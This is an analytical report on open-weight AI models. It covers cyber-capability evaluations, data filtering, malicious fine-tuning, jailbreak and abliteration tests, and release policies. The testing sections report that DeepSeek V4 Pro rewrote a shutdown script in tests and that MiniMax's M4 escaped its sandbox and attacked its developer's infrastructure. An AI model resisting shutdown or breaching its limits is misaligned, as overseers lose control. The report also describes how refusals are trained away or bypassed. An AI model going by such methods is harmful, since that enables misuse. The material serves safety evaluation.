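Moonshot tried data removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about as large as any that developers have published. The company launched it on its own service in late October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

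As that training grew, the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot attributed the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data, used between pretraining and final training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, though the security tasks cast some doubt on that. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights.

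Unusually, Moonshot also published a comparison with a version trained without the removal. Its internal test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it must make the program run code of the model's choosing within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of four models.

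| Model | Tasks solved | If there were 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal, unreleased | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Removing the data lowered K3.1 Pro's success rate by 9.5 percentage points. Its failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but it still solved about nine-tenths as many tasks as the unfiltered version. The unfiltered version had scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and removing the data reversed only a sixth of that gain.

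Even this small effect may be partly luck. All four scores match whole numbers out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed. Two equally capable models whose results varied independently would show a gap at least that large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. The experiment gives good evidence that removing the data did not make the model a weak hacker, but only slight evidence that the removal had any effect.

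Data removal probably achieved so little here compared with *Deep Ignorance* partly because it came late. K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, which already contained whatever K3 had learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, and nobody has published such an experiment on a model of Kimi's size.

General coding skill is probably the larger reason. An exploit is a program, and most of the work of writing one is ordinary engineering. It involves reading unfamiliar code, finding where it mishandles its input, running it, working out why it crashed and trying again, all of which good programmers do without having studied security. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro heavily on that kind of work, and the model scored 65.7% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Specialised security knowledge matters even less when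 the source code and a hint are already supplied. Developers can filter descriptions of attack techniques out of the training data, but removing debugging too would ruin the product.

Fine-tuning would probably restore the missing skill, though the announcement does not address this. The unfiltered version learned the skill from material that Moonshot had already collected, and much writing on software security is public, unlike instructions for biological weapons. Fine-tuning would cost more than it did for O'Brien's small models, because K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, fifteen times as many as they do. At the same $3 an hour, training on 300 million tokens would cost roughly $1,500, but training so large a model across many chips is difficult, which could multiply that cost several times.

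An attacker has little reason to restore the removed data. Doing so could be expected to recover at most 9.5 points, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, had already scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's restraint would matter more if other open-weight developers shared it. MiniMax has since said that it reduced some cybersecurity abilities in M4, but nobody can tell by how much without a comparison like Moonshot's.

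### What happened after the weights came out

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within a day of the date it had promised. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. According to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), they take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, the same as K3.

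The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where models practise attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on such tests.

Both models used the same harness and standard hacking tools, with no internet connection. The institute tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off and Kimi as Moonshot's hosted service provides it (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). One range imitates a small company that follows basic security advice, with live antivirus software on every machine and the weaker login methods disabled. Kimi broke through the whole network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches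 Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better. A successful run with Kimi cost about $42. Neither model finished the hardest range.

The institute did not have the unfiltered version, so its test can't show how much the data removal helped. It does show that, even after the removal, K3.1 Pro was about as capable on these networks as a model that Anthropic gives only to people it has vetted. Simulated networks are easier than real ones in some ways, most obviously because no one is trying to remove the intruder. Still, this independent test used different tasks and supports the same conclusion as Moonshot's own 81% figure.

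Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers needed no jailbreak. Downloading the weights therefore removed hardly any protection against misuse for hacking, because the hosted model had so little. British and American government testers found that the safeguards of its predecessor, Kimi K3, also did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, TechInformed reports. K3 was a much weaker hacker, though, which limited the harm it could do. It could not achieve full code execution on any of 41 tasks involving V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, while the best comparison models managed 20 on average. K3.1 Pro is far more capable and, on this evidence, no more likely to refuse.

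### Problems still unsolved

Casper and colleagues list sixteen open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several concern data filtering, which they regard as promising but hard to do well at full scale. Training data comes in many languages and includes images and audio, and the same passage can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something. It may then have to train the model again from the start, which would be very hard for a company short of chips.

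Nobody can yet predict which abilities a given set of training data will produce. Models can combine scattered facts into knowledge that no single document contains, so a filter that checks documents one at a time could let through all the facts a model needs to assemble dangerous knowledge. Filtering out one subject might also weaken a model in another without any standard test showing it.

Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite their biology documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data. They found no convincing advantage over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the trained model's score on the biology test. They suspect that even false texts made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better.

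Other proposals would let outsiders use part of a model before the developer publishes all of it. In a split deployment, users run most of the model on their own machines while the developer keeps the remaining layers on a server, which lets it watch for misuse and stop the service. The two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, which is easy when the hidden part is small. No one knows how much of a very large model a developer would have to hold back to prevent this.

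Encryption could in principle let users hold a complete model that runs only on inputs the developer has approved and encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, around a hundred thousand times fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro has. A developer could also restrict a model to particular secure chips, but many users don't have this specialised hardware. All these arrangements would be temporary, since their purpose is to let the developer learn how people use the model before it releases the weights permanently.

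After publication, developers and researchers can try to trace a model's spread. Comparing two sets of weights can reveal whether one model descends from another, even when its publisher has renamed it. A developer can also add a watermark, a hidden feature that identifies the model. Some watermarks depend on the software that generates the text, so users can switch them off. Building the watermark into the weights makes it harder to remove, but researchers still struggle to make watermarks that are both hard to notice and hard to erase. A watermark that survived could help investigators identify the model used in an attack, but it would not enable the developer to prevent further attacks.

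## Testing open-weight models before and after release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before the release, it trained a copy of the larger model to stop refusing and to get better at biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the copy beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

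The copy's score is the better estimate of how much help a user could get from gpt-oss, because anyone can download the model. If it ran only on OpenAI's servers, zero would be a fair estimate for as long as the safeguards held.

### What the tester has to change

Testers of a closed model measure what people can get out of the whole system, including its safeguards. With an open-weight model, they have to measure what people could get from the weights after removing the safeguards and improving the model's performance as much as possible. That requires leaving out the classifiers, training away the refusals, fine-tuning the model on the dangerous subject, and running it in the best available harness with many attempts. A tester who skips one of these steps will probably underestimate the danger. For example, a model that no longer refuses may still fail a biology test because it can't search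 the web, but an attacker could easily add a search tool.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires studying it under malicious fine-tuning. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) offers software for a simpler comparison of a model's dangerous abilities before and after someone removes its safeguards.

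According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), testers use three main methods to judge whether a model could help with weapons or hacking. They give it questions and tasks that a computer can score, have experts try to get dangerous help from it, or run a trial that compares people who have the model with people who don't. All three can mislead if the tested version of an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests, because the results then partly measure the refusals, which a real attacker would have removed beforehand.

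### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker who has technical skill, good training software, the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They started from a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained it with the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

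They first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on them fell to nearly 0%. With a little tuning, the training did not harm the model's general scientific ability.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to browse the web while it reasoned, because browsing had substantially raised earlier models' scores on biology tests. The training questions came from public biology datasets and OpenAI's own collections. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers therefore had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into procedures from the internet, and they trained gpt-oss to spot them. A novice probably couldn't assemble all this data, so the test was harsher than a novice's attack would be.

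OpenAI researchers compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse and with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its risk framework at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that was less capable than o3 would therefore also be below High.

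| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on making a biological weapon | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Fixing problems in 52 unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

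The nonprofit SecureBio helped run four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well on these as o3, and three to five points better than R1-0528 with browsing.

For hacking, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a deliberate flaw to find hidden text. The model had a web browser and a terminal with standard hacking tools, and the researchers blocked every website they could find that contained solutions. The training had very little effect. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. On five cyber ranges, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed anything without hints.

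In biology, most of the improvement had come from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches. Repeated attempts could make up for some of this, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would risk discovery.

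OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. Before releasing the weights, OpenAI also asked whether doing so would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

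### How far to trust the gpt-oss result

The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but did not do the same to the Chinese models, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look worse than it was. The marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release added to what people could already download, was therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest.

OpenAI's tests had other limits, so a determined attacker might do better than OpenAI did. The training sets were small and contained no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software, and the harness was simple. OpenAI also did not put back the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

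In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel raise a more serious objection to the decision rule itself. They object that OpenAI compared its model with a baseline that shifts as new models are released, relied on its own internal framework and had no outside oversight. A shifting baseline lets small increases in danger add up. If each new model may be three points more dangerous than the best one already available, ten releases can add thirty points without any of them failing the test. Wallace and colleagues give much the same warning and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk. OpenAI did so by checking its model against the High threshold, but another developer could copy the comparison and leave out the threshold.

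The reassuring result for hacking is also out of date. Fine-tuning couldn't make gpt-oss a good hacker because the model was poor at long tasks in general, and newer open-weight models are far better at them. Kimi K3.1 Pro broke through the British institute's simulated company network without any malicious fine-tuning.

### How few developers run such tests

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, their review for the research organisation RAND, argues that existing practices largely suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights, and proposes a set of "proportional evaluation" (PE) practices instead. Only one family met practices PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

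The exception may well be gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues say in their own paper that they know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, and Casper also worked on the RAND review.

Only one family out of 37 passed, so the failure can't be limited to Chinese developers. Western developers also used weaker tests before gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues cite the reports on Gemma and Llama 3, in which Google and Meta estimated possible harm from how often the models refused unsafe prompts.

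Still, Western developers ran the best-documented tests, while several of the clearest omissions were by Chinese developers. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, DeepSeek does not appear to have run any safety tests before it released V3.2 in late 2025. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, its June 2026 model. Z.ai also reported no results on the model's safeguards or hacking ability, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. Any of these companies may have run tests and kept the results private, but outsiders would then have to take the company's word that a release is safe.

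Chinese developers' safety practices began to change in the second half of 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot published a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with and without security data, and DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment.

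Thorough testing does not always require a budget like OpenAI's. Before releasing version 1.5 of the open model Apertus, its Swiss developers tested "abliterated" candidates. Abliteration finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it, which costs much less than OpenAI's method. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), testers held long conversations with these versions about chemical, biological and similar threats, and compared the help they got with the results of a quick web search. A commercial security firm and a Swiss government cyber-defence centre separately evaluated the model's hacking skills. This test is less severe than malicious fine-tuning because abliteration removes refusals without teaching the model anything new.

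### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

After a release, anyone with enough hardware can test the weights, and several organisations have done so. SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. SaferAI had been unable to finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because of refusals.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are more mixed and help explain SaferAI's. The agency ran the downloaded weights on its own servers without adding safeguards. It made 30 requests with a stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading a network's defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

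CAISI also gave the model ten tasks that involved building a working exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine, with up to 300 messages per task. GLM-5.2 never refused. Its training seems to make it refuse when a user states a malicious purpose, but not when the user requests the same kind of work without stating a purpose, so an attacker can leave the purpose out. If SaferAI's tasks were more like these ten than the 30 openly malicious requests, the two sets of results agree.

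GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, so a wrong answer could score as high as a correct one.

The American models in these safeguard tests had their providers' classifiers switched on, while the Chinese models had only the safeguards trained into their weights. The tests fairly compare what an attacker faces with each, but they are weak evidence of which company is better at training its models to refuse.

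Z.ai did two extra weeks of safety work on its next model, but that does not seem to have been enough. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting models of this kind, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

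### What government testers found in DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3

The UK's AI Security Institute measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in mid-2026, and the models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ten runs on a simulated company network. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, usually one that involved working out how a compiled program operates. The testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

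In July 2026, the British and American agencies UK AISI and CAISI jointly found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 exploit-writing tasks and ten attempts at a simulated network. The agencies call the assessment preliminary, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

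The British and American tests mainly measured ability, and the observations about refusals were a by-product. Those observations show that the models will do offensive work when someone assigns it in a test environment. They don't include a refusal rate for the requests a real criminal might make, and they don't cover biology, where V4-Pro or K3 may behave differently.

Safeguards in Chinese models seem to have improved somewhat in the past year. In September 2025, NIST (2025), the agency that houses CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks much better. But the models come from different companies and CAISI tested them with different requests, so the two results can't establish how large the improvement was.

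### Concordia AI's test with and without guardrails

Few published tests compare the same open-weight model with and without its provider's safeguards. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) does so for an August 2026 version of DeepSeek's main model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and paid a fee agreed in advance. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

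The assessment covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model's resistance to being switched off. In the shutdown test, which falls under loss of control, the model rewrote the script in 40% of cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

Concordia AI advises caution with the result because the model often showed signs of recognising the test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or may treat the shutdown as part of a puzzle to solve. Neither percentage is therefore a good estimate of behaviour in ordinary use. The difference between them is probably more reliable, since the model could recognise the test in both conditions. A second Chinese safety group had found something similar in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's latest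 model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

Concordia AI's jailbreak results are more directly relevant to misuse. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model's replies, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

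Concordia AI also found V4 Pro less dangerous in all five areas than the best open-weight and closed models. The model could help someone find and exploit a software flaw but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself, which limits the harm its weak safeguards could allow.

### Whether refusal rates matter when anyone can remove them

A Chinese developer could object that these tests are unfair because its hosted service may be much better guarded than the weights alone. CAISI accepts that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's hosted services might give different results. Concordia AI's findings support this for DeepSeek, whose model with guardrails was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the assessment. Guarding the hosted service has some value even when the weights are public, because many people will use whatever service is easiest.

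But an attacker doesn't have to use the developer's service, because other companies host the same weights and decide for themselves which safeguards to add. The developer's own service may also lack effective guardrails. Moonshot's hosted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, refused none of the British institute's tasks.

A different objection is that refusal rates hardly matter for an open-weight model, since anyone can remove the refusals. This is largely right about determined attackers. The released version of gpt-oss refused every question on the biological weapons test, but Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of abliterated versions made since. On this view, SaferAI's contrast between GLM-5.2 and Claude mainly shows that GLM-5.2's weights were released and Claude's weren't. Even if GLM-5.2 had refused every task, a modified copy without refusals would probably have appeared soon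 after.

Refusals still stop some people. Someone acting on impulse may not know that modified versions exist, and a company that builds a product on the weights will usually keep the refusals in place. The refusal rate is also a rough sign of how much work the developer put into safety, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the weights are when someone is willing to modify them.

Testers need to measure a model's ability after removing its refusals, and public tests of the strongest Chinese models have mostly not done this. CAISI tested no version with the refusals removed and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The British institute made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Concordia AI tested the model with prompts and did not alter its weights.

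How much these tests underestimate the danger probably depends on the subject. The gpt-oss experiment suggests the gap is small for hacking, where the models rarely refuse and general skill matters most. It may be much larger for biology, where removing refusals and adding a browser made most of the difference. One experiment on a 2025 model is weak evidence, but repeating it on a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost far more than most outside testers can spend, so developers are better placed to do it. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's December policy requires a test without guardrails before the company releases weights, but a test that only switches off the filters on DeepSeek's servers would leave the model's refusal training in place.

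## The rules developers set for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will decide which models to release and in what form. ChinaTechNews calls it China's first risk policy specifically for open-weight release. DeepSeek still intends to publish weights, though perhaps not those of its most capable models.

### How DeepSeek sorts its models

The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation (persuading or deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without human direction. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek's testers ask of each risk what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available where it will run can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

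刘 reports that DeepSeek separates ability from inclination because a model that can deceive people may have no tendency to do so. The distinction is useful for loss of control, where the model itself would cause the harm, but much less useful for hacking or weapons, because a person supplies the intention and can train away any tendency to refuse.

The answer to the third question depends on how people get the model, so DeepSeek requires separate approval for the hosted service and the weights. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek tests the model in all four areas without the hosted service's safeguards.

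DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier in each risk area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones.

Tier L1 covers models that fall below the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can host these models and publish their weights once they pass the ordinary safety assessment.

A model falls in tier L2 if it equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must compare the model's risk with a red line, a level of risk it considers unacceptable. It must also complete the test without server-side filters, consider releasing the model in stages, and add safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release. The company's AI ethics committee must explicitly approve the release of the weights.

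Tier L3 covers models that equal or exceed the leading closed models. DeepSeek will keep the weights private unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company records that margin internally. The committee must approve releases in this tier too.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

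Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of the teams that manage releases. This rule makes the safety evidence more independent than the decision, because people who build and sell the model sit on the committee that weighs that evidence. A company could reasonably want their knowledge on the committee, but the published accounts mention no veto for security staff or outsiders.

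### One invented model, strong only at hacking

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is very good at hacking and mediocre at everything else. The scores below are made up, and a higher score means more dangerous. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits.

| Risk area | Invented model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 68 | 60 | 75 | L2 |
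| Chemical and biological | 35 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 55 | 65 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 60 | L1 |

The model averages about 43, well below the open-weight average of 52.5, so a rule based on overall ability would not require the extra steps. But DeepSeek classifies each area separately, and the model's L2 result for hacking is enough to require them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that an overall benchmark ranking does not decide the tier.

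DeepSeek might host this model fairly soon, with filters that block requests for attacks. To release the weights, it would need a safeguard that still works after they are downloaded, such as removing security material from the training data. If that lowered the hacking score from 68 to 58, the new version would presumably count as L1. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to a real example, since removing security data moved it from just above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to just below it. When the boundary between tiers depends on a comparison with one other model, small measurement errors can change a model's tier.

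If the invented model had scored 76 for hacking, it would be in L3, and DeepSeek would by default keep the weights private. The tier also depends on which other models have been released by then. If another company published an open-weight model that scored 70, the original model, which scored 68, would drop from L2 to L1. Likewise, a new closed model scoring 90 would move the version that scored 76 from L3 to L2.

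The closed models are also hard to measure because their classifiers can block the test tasks, as Claude Fable 5's did. A developer that treated the resulting low score as the model's true ability would put nearly every competent open-weight model in L3 for hacking. To learn what the closed model can do, DeepSeek would need results from someone who can test it without safeguards, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Those results usually appear after the model's launch and cover only a few tests.

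The Chinese and English accounts of the tiers differ on what DeepSeek compares. 程 describes levels of risk, while Yicai Global describes levels of capability. The difference could decide a real case, because an open-weight model might be less capable than Claude Fable 5.2 but riskier, since it has no safeguards outside its weights. Comparing capability with no safeguards on either model would at least treat both models alike.

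### Red lines from Shanghai

A red line is supposed to stay fixed when rivals release stronger models. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute.

The first version of that framework, from July 2025, used two kinds of threshold to divide models into three zones. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning, for instance that a model has acquired an ability an attacker would need. Crossing a red line means the risk is intolerable. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone they should strengthen safeguards and control access, and in the red zone they should suspend deployment, development or both.

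The framework assesses a model by its abilities, where people will use it and who might misuse it. A model that can write exploits poses a smaller threat inside one company's security team than as a public download. The same framework can therefore cover both hosted services and weights. DeepSeek similarly considers a model's inclinations, resources and surroundings as well as its ability. In a technical report accompanying the framework's first version, the Shanghai laboratory placed every frontier model it tested in the green or yellow zone, but those were the models of mid-2025, which were far worse at hacking than today's.

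DeepSeek's L2 broadly resembles the yellow zone, which is defined by what a model can do. But a model enters L2 because nobody has yet published the weights of a stronger one, so the L2 boundary moves when someone publishes a stronger model.

Concordia AI helped write the framework that DeepSeek cites and carried out the paid assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Experts who know both the rules and the model are useful, but an assessor who helped write the framework is less likely than an outsider to notice if one of its red lines is in the wrong place.

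### Moonshot and MiniMax

Moonshot's much shorter rule is not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. It covers only hacking, so it would not restrict the release of a model that was unusually good at biology.

The effect of Moonshot's rule depends on what "frontier" means. If it means the best ability of any model, open or closed, Moonshot can publish everything up to the level of the strongest closed system, which amounts to DeepSeek's L1 and L2 without the committee. If it means the best ability that anyone can already download, the rule is stricter than DeepSeek's, because it forbids even a small advance over other open-weight models. The word "absolute" favours the first reading, but Moonshot's decision to remove security data fits the second at least as well, since the unfiltered model would have beaten the best open-weight rival in Moonshot's comparison.

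Moonshot AI also fixed its schedule in advance, promising to release K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks after the hosted launch. Problems with a model can surface during such a gap, but a public promise makes it awkward to act on them. DeepSeek's separate approvals are better in this respect, because launching the hosted model doesn't commit the company to publishing the weights.

MiniMax plans to publish M4's weights after its safety evaluations but set no firm date. On 4 December, the company's public repository for M4 contained a technical report but no weights or licence.

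MiniMax had reason to be cautious because, during training and testing, M4 had chained several software flaws to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers run a model, and had attacked the company's infrastructure. It had also broken some published encryption schemes. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that these findings led MiniMax to harden its internal systems. Ma writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper that presents the new limits as proof that Chinese companies act responsibly. Still, a company gains little from admitting that its own model attacked it, unless it wants to advertise the model's power.

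MiniMax will give M4's full cyberattack skills only to vetted research institutions, according to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026). Ma adds that these must be "compliant domestic research institutions", so a European hospital's security team could not apply. Anthropic and OpenAI also vet their users, but unlike them, MiniMax plans to release the weights of a closely related model while keeping the strong version private. An attacker might be able to fine-tune the released model back to full strength.

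DeepSeek would probably place M4 in L2 or L3 for hacking. MiniMax has taken several of the steps that DeepSeek requires at L2, including weakening the dangerous ability, testing before publication and releasing in stages. It goes further by promising a third-party evaluation. But neither TechNode nor Ma mentions any test result that would stop MiniMax from publishing, and an evaluation is a weaker safeguard if the model does not have to pass it.

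### Other developers that publish weights

Z.ai, then named Zhipu, made the earliest promise of the Chinese companies discussed here when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework that defined intolerable risks and explained how they would keep their models from posing them. Two years later, The Next Web found no such framework for GLM-5.2. Z.ai later delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but that decision covered only one model, and the company had no public rule that outsiders could use to predict how it would handle the next.

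Alibaba has long withheld its largest models without a safety rule requiring it to. It kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max on its own servers and published smaller members of the same families. On 4 December 2026, the day after DeepSeek's policy appeared, TechNode listed a new open model from Alibaba, Qwen4-35B-A3B. Its name indicates 35 billion parameters, about one-eightieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro has. Keeping the best model for paying customers limits what others can download, but it is a commercial practice that Alibaba could change with the market without giving a safety reason. Ma says that Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly announced new limits on misuse, without giving details.

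Western publishers of weights have had written rules for longer. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), Meta says it will stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan, such as spreading a biological weapon. It will not release a model that would give significant help without fully enabling the plan, and it can release one that would give no significant help. The word "uniquely" makes the top threshold depend partly on what other models can do, because a model no longer uniquely enables an attack once another model enables it too.

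OpenAI used both kinds of rule for gpt-oss, checking it first against the fixed High threshold and then against other open-weight models. DeepSeek compares its model with others first, and the result determines whether it has to check the model against a fixed limit.

### Thresholds at the closed laboratories

The closed laboratories mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do, regardless of what others have released, including dangerous open-weight models. For example, in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High when it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical when it could open new ones.

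OpenAI can still deploy a hosted model that crosses one of these thresholds if it has adequate safeguards, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. It must have them before deploying a High model, and during development for a Critical one. For an open-weight developer, a model that is too dangerous without server-side protection is unsuitable for publication. An equally strict threshold therefore restricts an open-weight developer more, which may partly explain why these companies prefer relative rules.

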